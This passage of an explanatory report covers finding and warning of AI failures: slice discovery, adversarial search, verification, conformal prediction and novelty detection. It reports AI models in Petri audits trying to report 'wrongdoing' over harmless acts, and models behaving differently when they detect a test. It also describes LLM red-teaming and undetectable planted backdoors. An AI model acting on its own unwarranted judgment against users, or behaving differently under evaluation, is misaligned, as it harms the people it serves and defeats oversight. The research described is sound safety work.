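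The method also works only for an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, because an insurer needs comparable records to learn from. Munich Re insists on a single specified task for a similar reason. Better prices can stop one customer from subsidising another, but they do not make losses independent. Xu and colleagues accept that insurers would still need limits, reinsurance, exclusions or public support for failures that affect many customers at once.

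### Sharing the largest losses

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares arrangements that could help with correlation or with losses too large for one insurer.

| Proposal | Condition it helps to restore | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A second model supplier for each customer | Independent losses | The backup must be ready, and may share the same errors |
| An insurer owned by its members | Affordable premiums | Members in one industry may rely on the same model |
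| A reinsurance pool | Independence and affordability across many insurers | It is hard to define which AI users belong |
| Catastrophe bonds | A limit on the insurer's loss | There is no agreed event that would trigger payment |
| A government backstop | Affordable cover for extreme losses | Companies may take more risk at public expense |

An AI mutual, an insurer owned by its members, would pay small, frequent claims from their contributions and buy outside cover for large ones. Nuclear power offers a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer gave discounts for good results. Trout and colleagues credit this system with helping to reduce serious incidents. An AI mutual could require its members to test new model versions before using them, which might prevent some shared failures.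 If the remaining failures hit every member at once, the mutual could not spread the cost very far.

Investors in a catastrophe bond earn interest in return for the risk of losing their money if a specified disaster occurs. For AI, the contract might define the disaster as a provider's model being unavailable for a certain number of hours. But a long outage could cause little damage and a wrong answer could cause a great deal, so payouts might not match losses. Insurers and investors would need better data to choose a suitable trigger for payment.

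Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI disasters costing up to about $50 billion, but almost none beyond that. They cite terrorism insurance, which collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Major construction projects stopped and airlines grounded flights until governments stepped in. A public backstop for AI would pay losses above a set level, while insurers would bear a share of the losses so that they still had a reason to prevent them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* predicts that such a backstop will be the last of the arrangements to appear, because no AI failure has yet been costly enough to force governments and insurers to agree on one.

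## Can the fragile regions be found before deployment?

An insurer can price a model's failures without knowing which inputs cause them, but a developer has to find a failure region before repairing it or keeping inputs out of it. A radiologist did this by hand for the collapsed-lung detector, and researchers have tried to automate the search. Their methods need different resources, such as labelled examples, people who can label new ones, or a simulator.

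### Grouping a model's errors

A slice is a describable subset of the data, such as X-rays that show a chest drain. Slice discovery programs search a set of labelled examples for slices on which a trained model does badly. Developers must use examples held back from training because, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains, deep learning models often fit their training data almost perfectly, leaving few errors to group.

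*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a three-step method. In the first step, a separate model such as CLIP turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. CLIP learned from images paired with text, so it can also turn a phrase into an embedding that can be compared with an image's.

Second, the program sorts the images into slices. For each image and each possible slice j, it calculates how well the image fits:

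fit = π_j × N_j(z) × P_j(y)^γ × P_j(ŷ)^γ

Here z is the image's embedding, y is its correct label and ŷ is the label the model gave it. π_j is the slice's share of all images, N_j is a bell curve around the centre of the slice, and P_j is how common each label is within the slice. The program adjusts the slices until the images fit them as well as possible. If γ is 0, it groups images by appearance alone. With a higher γ, images in a slice must also share a correct label and a predicted label, so collapsed lungs that the model called healthy tend to end up together.

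Third, the program describes each slice by subtracting the average embedding of the whole class from that of the slice and picking the phrase that best matches the difference. For a slice of trains in snow, subtracting the average train embedding should leave something close to "snow".

The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known slice of the data where the model did badly. Some slices were rare, some were ones where a shortcut the model had learned failed, and others had many wrong labels. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%. Its success rate on unknown weaknesses could be higher or lower.

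Later methods change how the program describes a slice. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on retesting systems built on language models, summarises one called LADDER. For each class, LADDER compares the average embedding of the images the model got right with that of the images it got wrong, then retrieves sentences that match the difference.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that such descriptions usually come from a separate language model, so they may have little to do with how the classifier reached its answer. They use a classifier that first predicts concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and makes a diagnosis from those concepts alone. Their program changes one concept at a time and measures how much the diagnosis changes. It then groups the errors by the concepts that matter most and identifies the ones most responsible for each group. It recovered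 well-known biases better than earlier methods. But developers have to build the classifier this way from the start, and the program can only identify causes on its list of concepts.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A slice is useful only if someone can work out from it where the model fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students and a model that detected objects in everyday photographs. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs. Some sets came from Domino, some from another slice discovery program called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. For each set, the student described a group of photographs on which the model seemed to do badly.

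The researchers then looked for photographs that matched each description and found enough to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. They ran the model on these photographs and counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
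|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The students found the slices from both programs easier to describe, but a description that fitted most of the photographs was no more likely to be correct. Of all the descriptions of these slices, 61% were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs.

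A slice can mislead people because the program that finds it selects for errors. Suppose a model detects trains with 90% accuracy, whether or not there is snow. Among 1,000 photographs of trains in snow, it misses about 100. A program that looks for similar images with many errors could return 20 of those 100. People who see them will agree that they show trains in snow, and may wrongly conclude that snow causes the errors. To help with this, *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) offers a tool that tries to retrieve every example matching a developer's description, including those that the model gets right.

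People also interpret the same slice differently. Three students described each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only a quarter of the programs' slices. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. Slice discovery is therefore better at suggesting where a model might fail than at confirming it, and developers should check each suggestion on new data before acting on it.

### Choosing which inputs to label

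Slice discovery needs labels, so it can't help a clinic that has thousands of new photographs but no diagnoses for them. *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2023) presents a way to find groups of errors while asking experts to label as few images as possible. The method links two images if each is among the other's nearest neighbours by embedding. In the paper's experiments, a failure pattern was a linked group of at least ten images that the model got wrong.

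The program works in rounds. In each one, it picks 25 images, and experts provide the correct labels. It then uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts unknown values from known values nearby, to estimate which other images the model has got wrong. Leaving aside a second factor that compares the labels the model gave, the similarity of two images whose embeddings are a distance d apart is:

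similarity = exp(−d² / 2h²)

The constant h sets how far the influence of a label extends. Suppose the experts have labelled a single image, which the model got wrong, and the program gives that error a score of 3. In a simplified version of the method, the score of any other image is 3 times its similarity to the first, and its estimated chance of being an error is 1 / (1 + exp(−score)). That chance is 86% for an image at a distance of h from the first, 60% at 2h, and 50% for a very distant image. These figures would be far too high as real error rates, but the program uses them only to rank the images.

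The program can also give weight to variety, because the highest-ranked images in a round could all be near-duplicates. For two images with similarity s, the variety score is 1 − s², which is about 0.02 for near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.99 and 1 for images with nothing in common. Once the labels confirm a failure pattern, the program treats the images in it as if the model had got them right. This lowers the estimates for their neighbours, so the search moves elsewhere.

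Nguyen and Nguyen tested the method on 15 collections of about 6,000 images each. After experts had labelled 20% of the images, the version that ignored variety had found 33% of the failure patterns on average, compared with 6% for random choice and 2% for each of two standard methods for choosing the labels that most improve a model. Looking only for variety was hardly better than choosing at random. Ignoring variety worked better than giving both aims equal weight when most errors were isolated (29% of patterns against 14%), but worse when most errors belonged to patterns (38% against 52%).

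The method had found only about a third of the patterns after roughly 1,200 labels per collection, even though conditions were favourable because the models got between 9% and 26% of the images wrong. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would make about six errors on 6,000 images, too few for even one pattern of ten errors. The method also assumes that related errors have similar embeddings, so it would help little with errors scattered among images the model gets right.

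### Learning from weaker versions

When a simulator can detect failures, developers can run many more tests without anyone labelling the results, but failures may still be too rare to guide a search. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated car that had to avoid walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. Each run started from a random track or body position. A typical trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 runs. By the rule of three, developers would need about 330,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more than the agent's entire training had taken.

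However, earlier versions of the same agent had fallen often. The researchers used the records from training to teach a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition and the version of the agent. To test the final agent, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

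Uesato and colleagues explain why this can work with a simplified formula:

chance of failure = g(x) × h(v)

Here g(x) is the difficulty of starting condition x, and h(v) is the weakness of version v. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, its records contain 1,000 times as many failures to learn g from. The developers may still have a poor estimate of h for the final agent, but they don't need it to rank the starting conditions.

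The table gives median results for five agents of each type. The reduction is the median of the individual reductions, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the other two figures.

| Agent | Random runs per failure | Runs per failure with learned search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

The saving in time was smaller because the researchers also had to train the predictor. With training time included, the search was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

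All of this depends on the final agent failing in ways that resemble the failures of weaker versions. The researchers also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This was often much faster than random testing, but one humanoid had learned to handle every replayed start and still fell from other positions. The learned predictor can generalise beyond the recorded starts, but it would not help find a weakness that only the final agent has.

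A search that stops at the first failure also leaves the size and shape of the failure region unknown. Dietterich's 2025 lecture *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* describes an attempt by Moss and colleagues to map the whole region for a system that detects runways. Their program fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next simulated cases. It favours likely conditions about which little is known, cases near the edge of a known failure region, and cases inside one. Of the cases it chose, 57.2% fell in failure regions, compared with 0.6% of cases chosen at random.

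### Language models that test other language models

Developers can also have one language model write tests for another. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used a model to write half a million questions for a chatbot and a classifier to check the replies. The classifier flagged more than 18,000 replies, or about 3.7%, as offensive.

The researchers then rewarded the question-writing model for drawing out offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40%, but in one version 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The model had found one failure region and kept returning to it. A search that aims only for a high success rate can therefore reveal less about where a system fails than a search with a lower success rate.

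More recent tools, such as Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, test longer interactions. In Petri, a person describes a situation, and an auditor model plays the user, simulates any tools needed, and can go back to try a different approach. Another model reads the transcripts and scores them for problems such as deception. Anthropic first tested 14 leading models in 111 of these situations. Some models tried to report wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets, a failure that few people would have thought to test for.

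These tools need no labelled examples, but a person still chooses the starting situations, and the auditor model probably won't write prompts very different from those it has learned to write. Language models often make the same mistakes, so the model that scores the transcripts may accept a wrong answer because it shares the error of the model under test. A model that detects an artificial situation may also behave differently in real use.

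### Proving that no failure exists

A search that finds nothing may have missed something. Formal verification instead uses mathematics to prove that a model has no failures within a certain set of inputs. The usual claim concerns one image, x, and a small distance, ε:

for every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel, the classifier gives the same label as for x

There are too many such images to test one by one, so the program calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a tiny network receives one number, x, between 0.5 and 0.7. One part calculates a = 2x and another calculates b = x. The network answers "harmless" if a − b is more than 0.35. Since a is between 1.0 and 1.4 and b is between 0.5 and 0.7, the program calculates that a − b is at least 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3, which is too low to prove that the answer is always "harmless".

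In fact, a − b is always at least 0.5. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest a, which requires x = 0.5, with the highest b, which requires x = 0.7. The program can fix this by splitting the range in two. If x is between 0.5 and 0.6, then a − b is at least 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. If x is between 0.6 and 0.7, it is at least 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. Both are above 0.35, so the proof succeeds. For a large network, one split is rarely enough, and each further level of splitting can double the number of cases, so thirty levels could produce about a billion.

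Even a successful proof applies only to images close to the one it was made for. For small greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, a proof that allows every pixel to vary by 0.1 in either direction covers at most one fifth of each pixel's range. Covering every possible image would therefore take at least 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, such proofs. Nearly all of these images are meaningless noise, but nobody has a formula that picks out the ones a clinic might receive. A photograph of a new patient will usually differ from every verified image by far more than 0.1 in some pixels, so none of the proofs will apply to it.

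The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that small pixel changes are often the wrong thing to check. They matter for some attacks, but a limit on the size of pixel changes cannot describe how a change in the weather alters an image. The report considers it promising to have a generative model learn realistic changes and then verify a classifier against them. The guarantee would depend on how well the generative model had learned those changes.

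Scale is another obstacle. According to the report, researchers compare verification methods on collections of small images, and these methods are orders of magnitude short of the scale of the best perception models. The report concludes that existing methods cannot feasibly give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

A weaker guarantee, with a small chance of being wrong, is possible for larger networks. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had a classifier label many copies of an image, each with random noise added to every pixel, and took the most common answer. They showed that one can often certify that no small change to the original image would alter that answer. On ImageNet, they certified correct answers for 49% of images against changes of a certain small size, but each certificate applies to only one image.

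Dietterich proposes checking the gaps between known examples instead. For two similar training examples, x₁ and x₂, one would calculate:

largest value of | f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] |, for α between 0 and 1

Developers could look for the point between two examples where the model's output strays furthest from a straight line between its outputs for those examples. If it strays a long way, they could create an example at that point, find the right answer and retrain the model. Dietterich would compare examples by meaningful features, such as the positions of other cars, because a mixture of the pixels in two photographs is not a realistic scene. He warns that the methods available for finding this point may not work for large networks.

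### A hidden weakness in Go programs

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. The best programs have been stronger than any human for years. One of them, KataGo, learned mainly by playing millions of games against itself. People had used it heavily without noticing any general way to beat it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacking program could query the copy to predict its replies. Its first successful strategy exploited a technicality of the scoring rules by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After the researchers blocked this, the program found a more serious weakness. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded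 the ring. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the ring.

This strategy won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is far stronger than any human. The attacking program was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo without a computer's help. The strategy also worked against other leading Go programs, although the attacking program had never trained against them.

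KataGo's training probably missed the weakness because KataGo played against itself. An opponent that also misjudges rings is unlikely to set this trap, and the moves that prepare it are bad against an opponent that recognizes the trap. The records of weaker versions might not have helped either, because those versions would mostly have lost in more ordinary ways. The researchers found the weakness by training a program to beat KataGo in any way it could, even with otherwise bad play.

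### Does repairing a region remove the weakness?

KataGo's developers added positions with rings to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The others were retraining KataGo over several rounds, each time against a newly trained attacker, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none held up against newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the ring strategy.

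The retrained programs had apparently learned to handle the kinds of ring they had seen, but not to judge rings in general. Go should be an easy case for repair because it has exact rules, a computer can tell who won, and developers can generate as many practice games as their computing resources allow. Developers of medical or driving systems have none of these advantages to the same degree.

Dietterich reports a partial success with self-driving systems. A program called AdvSim takes a recorded traffic scene and alters how other vehicles move, looking for changes that make the system perform badly. The changes raised the number of collisions by 376%. After the developers retrained the system with the altered scenes, its collision rate fell to 17.7%. Dietterich leaves open how much repeating the process would help, and notes that the collision rate in these scenes is much higher than in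 normal driving.

A partial repair helps more against accidents than against attackers. If 1% of ordinary inputs fall in a failure region and retraining fixes 95% of it, accidental failures from that region drop from one in 100 inputs to one in 2,000. But an attacker who can search the remaining 5% may still succeed nearly every time.

### Estimating what remains unfound

Testers who have found several kinds of failure will want to know how likely they are to meet another. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published the solution in 1953. The Good–Turing estimator is:

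chance that the next trial shows a new kind ≈ N₁ / n

Here n is the number of trials so far and N₁ is the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once. If 12 kinds have each appeared once in 1,000 trials, the chance that the next trial produces a new kind is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

This is because 12 of the 1,000 trials showed a kind of failure that appeared in no other trial. A trial chosen at random from the 1,000 therefore has a 1.2% chance of showing a kind of failure absent from the other 999. The next trial should have nearly the same chance of showing a kind absent from the first 1,000.

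The estimate has a margin of error, which also depends on N₂, the number of kinds that have appeared exactly twice:

standard error ≈ √(N₁(1 − N₁/n) + 2N₂) / n

With N₁ = 12 and N₂ = 5, this is about 0.5 percentage points, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 2.1%.

The estimator assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Results from learned search or guided labelling don't meet this assumption, because those methods choose inputs that are likely to fail. Testers could use such results to estimate the chance that the next step of a similar search would find something new, provided the search did not keep changing direction, but not the chance that a user would. If the inputs change after deployment, the estimate may be too low, as may an ordinary failure rate.

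Testers also have to decide what counts as a kind of failure before they look at the results. If they treat every failure as its own kind, N₁ is the number of failures, and the formula gives the overall failure rate. If they put all failures into one kind, the estimate falls to zero once they have seen two. The most useful kinds are probably those that would need separate repairs, but testers may not be able to identify them until they have studied the failures.

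The estimate also doesn't show how many kinds of failure remain. A 1.2% chance of seeing a new kind could come from 12,000 kinds that each occur once in a million trials or from 120 that each occur once in 10,000. Developers could find most of the 120 with a few tens of thousands more trials, but finding most of the 12,000 would take millions. The estimate doesn't measure severity either, so the next new kind could be far worse than the first 12. Deliberate sabotage is even harder to rule out, because cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant failures that no efficient test will find.

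### What researchers still need

The National Academies list ten research gaps in making machine learning safe enough for critical systems. One is the lack of a practical way to prevent models from learning shortcuts, or at least to detect them. If developers can guess a shortcut in advance, they can change the training data so that it no longer works. Methods that learn true causes could help with shortcuts they can't guess, but these methods often require controlled experiments, which may be hard to run in safety-critical settings. Tools that show which parts of an image or which training examples led to an answer can also expose shortcuts, but they take too much human work to use at scale, which is another gap. The National Academies also call for verification methods that can handle larger networks, and for approaches that do more than scale up existing ones.

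Three of the gaps concern data and training. Developers lack good tools for specifying and collecting the data a component needs. Few public datasets exist for safety-critical uses, and the report calls for many more, divided into scenarios with an estimate of the harm that could result in each. It also calls for learning algorithms that keep risk low however common each scenario turns out to be. Two more gaps concern uncertainty. Existing methods represent and calibrate it poorly for complex predictions, such as the shape of a tumour or the future path of a cyclist.

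The last two gaps concern evaluation. Researchers mostly test models in isolation under expected conditions, and have only recently paid more attention to slightly unusual ones. According to the report, they have largely neglected whether a complete system can cope with conditions that nobody predicted. The report also recommends measures and safeguards tied to particular tasks and scenarios, because a general performance score is usually not enough to judge safety. It lists as an open question whether anyone can estimate how many kinds of object are missing from a model's training data. The Good–Turing estimator can give the chance of meeting a missing kind, but the number of missing kinds is much harder to estimate, because the data could lack a great many very rare ones without showing any sign of it.

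## Can a system warn that it is about to fail, and what if it cannot?

Slice discovery and similar methods look for failure regions before anyone relies on a system, whereas a warning is about a single input that has just arrived. A program that flags doubtful photographs one at a time might catch some of the skin classifier's errors, even if nobody can describe what the errors have in common.

### Confidence scores

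Most classifiers already produce something that looks like a warning. The network calculates a number, z, for each possible label, and a formula turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

score for label k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The classifier picks the label with the highest score, and developers treat that score as its confidence. If the raw scores z are 2 for "harmless" and −1 for "suspicious", the softmax formula converts them into a confidence of 95% in "harmless". The formula does not ensure that such answers are right 95% of the time. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) describes a clothing classifier that mislabelled one item with a confidence of 94%, higher than its confidence in a shirt it labelled correctly. Its training data contained many shirts like that one but hardly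 anything like the mislabelled item.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that 80% of the answers with a confidence of 80% are right. To measure miscalibration, researchers usually sort answers into bins of similar confidence and calculate:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

A calibrated score can still be useless as a warning. Suppose the skin classifier, which is right on 99% of photographs, gave every one a confidence of 99%. Its calibration error would be zero, but the score would only reflect the overall failure rate. To warn of failures, confidence must be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Researchers call this discrimination and often measure it by AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen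 wrong one. A constant score has an AUC of 0.5.

### Answering only above a threshold

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and refuses otherwise, usually passing the case to a person. A higher threshold leaves fewer errors but causes more refusals. The table shows how this might work for a system that makes 100 errors on 10,000 photographs, if its confidence tends to be low when it is wrong.

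| Photographs refused | Errors that remain | Failure rate on answered photographs | Right answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1% | 0 |
| The 5% with the lowest confidence | 40 | 0.42% | 440 |
| The 20% with the lowest confidence | 15 | 0.19% | 1,915 |
| A random 20% | 80 | 1% | 1,980 |

The first 500 refusals remove 60 errors, and the next 1,500 remove 25. The remaining errors have high confidence, so removing them also means refusing many correct answers.

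Developers often rescale an overconfident classifier's scores. Lahoti and colleagues point out that this doesn't change the order of the scores, so the classifier would refuse the same 500 photographs as before. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested popular methods for improving calibration and for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and found that many made a classifier's errors harder to separate from its right answers. The calibration methods often reduced overconfidence simply by bringing average confidence into line with accuracy. The detection methods lowered confidence on familiar inputs that the classifier got right. Zhu and colleagues had more success with training that steers a network towards settings where small changes to its internal numbers rarely change its answers.

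Lahoti and colleagues instead train a second model to predict a classifier's errors. It learns from the original training examples, each labeled by whether the classifier got it wrong. The second model also estimates why an input is risky, because the remedies differ. If two classes overlap, more data of the same kind won't separate them, and the system should refuse to answer. If the training data has few examples like the input, developers should collect more. If the classifier is too simple for the pattern, they should build a more capable one. In the researchers' experiments, the second model predicted failures better than earlier methods. A deep network, though, may make too few training errors for the second model to learn much from.

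### A guarantee about the average

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a guarantee. Suppose a model predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and a doctor wants a range that will contain the true result for 95% of patients. The procedure, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call split conformal prediction, has four steps:

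1. Train the model on one set of patients.
2. Use it to make predictions for n other patients whose results are known, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort these errors and find the kth smallest, where k = 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For each new patient, give the prediction plus or minus that error.

With 999 patients in the second set, k is 950. If the 950th smallest error is 8 mmHg, every new prediction gets a range of plus or minus 8 mmHg.

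The proof requires only that the new patient and the other 999 are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 1,000 patients could have arrived is equally likely. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The range contains the true result if the rank is 950 or lower, which has a probability of 950/1,000, or 95%. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a bad model produces wide ranges. It fails under distribution shift, because the new patient is no longer exchangeable with the other 999.

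For a classifier, the range becomes a set of labels. The skin classifier might return "harmless", "suspicious" or both, and both labels together act as a warning.

The 95% is a marginal guarantee, a promise about the average over all inputs. It is compatible with ranges that contain the true result for 99% of patients in one group and 59% in another, if the first group makes up nine tenths of the population:

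0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%

Of 1,000 patients, about 50 would get a wrong range, and 41 of those would come from the smaller group of 100. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which the doctor's statements are never right for patients under 25, but better than 95% accuracy for older patients keeps overall accuracy at 95%.

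### Why no method can promise this for every input

The patient would prefer a conditional guarantee, a promise of 95% for people exactly like them. Vovk proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) that this is generally impossible without assumptions about the data, and Lei and Wasserman proved a similar result. In the version that Angelopoulos and colleagues give, no exact input has a positive probability of occurring, which is roughly true of photographs or detailed medical records. If a method guarantees coverage of 1 − α for every input, whatever the data are like, then for any input x and any possible answer y:

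chance that the set for x contains y ≥ 1 − α

Since this applies to every answer, including absurd ones, the set gives almost no information. The blood pressure range would have to be infinitely wide at least 95% of the time. The skin classifier would have to include each of its two labels at least 95% of the time, so it would include both at least 90% of the time.

The proof compares two populations that are practically impossible to distinguish from the data. For any patient record x and any result y, such as a fall of 500 mmHg, the second population is the same as the first, except that one patient in a billion has exactly the record x and the result y. Everyone with record x there has the result y, so a method that delivers the promised coverage must include y in the range for x at least 95% of the time. But a sample of 999 patients has less than a one-in-a-million chance of including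 any of the added ones. The method therefore gets practically the same data from both populations, and must include y almost as often in the first. The difference shrinks to zero as the added patients are made rarer, so the method must include y at least 95% of the time in the first population too.

The theorem applies to ordinary populations as well as strange ones. A method cannot give narrow ranges when the data are well behaved and wide ones when they are not, because a finite sample never rules out an exception at x. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar results for estimates of the average outcome at each input.

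The theorem makes precise the difference between knowing how many failures will occur and knowing which inputs will cause them. A sample of 999 cases is enough to guarantee an average over all inputs, whatever the model, but without assumptions, no finite sample can guarantee anything useful about one new input. Warnings can still work well in practice, but the theorem rules out proving from data alone that they work for every input.

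Assuming that similar patients have similar results can help. If that is true, a method can learn about one patient from similar ones, and with enough data its coverage for each patient approaches 95%. This kind of assumption needs care when predicting whether a classifier will be right, because adversarial examples show that its answer can change from right to wrong between two images that look identical.

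### Guarantees for groups

A natural compromise is to protect every group of patients above a certain size, even if nobody has named it. There is a crude way to do this. If all the errors fell in one group, then:

failure rate in the group = overall failure rate / group's share of the population

Reducing the overall failure rate to 0.5% is enough to keep the rate at or below 5% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions, no method can achieve this with ranges that are substantially narrower on average.

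How much wider the ranges must be depends on how often large errors occur. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, a 99.5% range is only 43% wider than a 95% range, but the procedure needs at least 199 patients with known results to produce a finite 99.5% range. Protecting every group that makes up at least a thousandth of the population requires an overall coverage of 99.995%. That takes at least 19,999 such patients and, if errors are normal, ranges about twice as wide as the 95% range.

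Angelopoulos and colleagues show that developers can get a separate 95% guarantee for each group of patients they name in advance, such as men under 25. The developers repeat the last two steps of the conformal procedure separately in each group. The same approach works for groups defined by the true label, so a clinic could require the classifier's sets to include "suspicious" for 95% of the lesions that really are suspicious. Each group needs at least 19 examples for a 95% guarantee. With fewer, the procedure has to include every possible answer.

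Barber and colleagues also allow groups to overlap. Their method calculates a range for each sufficiently large group a patient belongs to and uses the widest. This works well only if the collection of groups is simple compared with the number of examples. A developer might want a guarantee for every set of similar photographs, meaning all those within some pixel-by-pixel distance of a given point. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. With fewer than about 75,000 such photographs as examples, the theorem implies that a slightly stronger form of the guarantee is as hard to provide for all these sets as for every possible group.

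Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018, applies the same idea to probabilities. It requires a score to be calibrated within every group on a list, as well as overall:

among members of group g with a score of v, the share of right answers ≈ v, for every g on the list and every v

The method starts with any set of confidence scores and looks for a group in which a score doesn't match the classifier's accuracy. Suppose the skin classifier is right on only 70% of the dim photographs to which it gives 99% confidence. The method lowers those scores to 70% and looks for the next mismatch. Correcting one group can make the scores wrong in another that overlaps it, but the process has to end because each correction reduces the average squared error of the scores. A correction that moves the scores of a share w of photographs by d reduces that error by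 w × d². The error starts at no more than 1, so if every correction affects at least 1% of photographs and moves their scores by at least 5 percentage points, there can be at most 40,000 corrections.

The list can include every group that a certain type of simple rule picks out, so nobody has to name the groups one by one. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a similar way to get partly around the impossibility theorem. The method gives each input a weight and requires the coverage errors to average to zero under that weighting. A weight of 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives the guarantee for that group.

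All these methods need a rule that picks out the group from the available data. A chest X-ray model could have had a separate guarantee for patients without a drain only if its developers had recorded drains or used a rule that could detect them. Even then, the guarantee would hold only on average across that group, and the model could still be much worse for some patients in it.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

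Systems often fail on inputs unlike anything in their training data, so another kind of warning relies on detecting unfamiliar inputs. According to Lohn, a detector can compare a new input with the training examples, check how the model's scores are spread across labels, or measure internal quantities such as gradients, which describe how the output would respond to small changes in the network. If the result crosses a threshold, the system treats the input as unfamiliar.

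Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, reports that deep learning has greatly improved novelty detectors for images, but that no method is guaranteed to detect everything new.

Lohn's more basic objection is that detecting an unfamiliar input "says little about how the model will behave". A model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 photographs come from a new camera. The classifier errs on 8% of these and on 1% of the rest, for a total of 114 errors. A detector flags 90% of the photographs from the new camera and, by mistake, 3% of the others. If its mistakes are independent of the classifier's, it flags 474 photographs and catches only about 17 of the 114 errors. The detector identifies most of the new camera's photographs, but 98 of the errors are on the familiar ones. Zhu and colleagues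 make a similar point about deployed systems, which mostly receive inputs from classes they were trained on.

Lohn concludes that testers must also measure how well a system performs on unfamiliar inputs. He suggests grading conditions from "near" to "very far" by their distance from the training data, then setting an acceptable failure rate for each grade based on how often the system will encounter those conditions.

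An organisation can use the share of inputs flagged to detect changes that it couldn't detect from any single flag. If the share of flagged photographs rises from 3% to 20% in a week, the inputs have probably changed, and the measured failure rate may no longer apply. Dietterich recommends tracking the number of anomalies and near misses to detect new kinds of failure before they cause harm. Some near misses are easy to record, such as a car braking hard or coming too close to an obstacle, but others don't appear in the usual measurements. If a car must stay two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian keeps that distance only by jumping out of the way, the car's log will show that it met the requirement. To count this as a near miss, a program must work out what would have happened if the pedestrian hadn't moved. Dietterich says that AI still needs methods for this.

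### Do AI agents' confidence ratings predict their failures?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used twelve metrics in four groups to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
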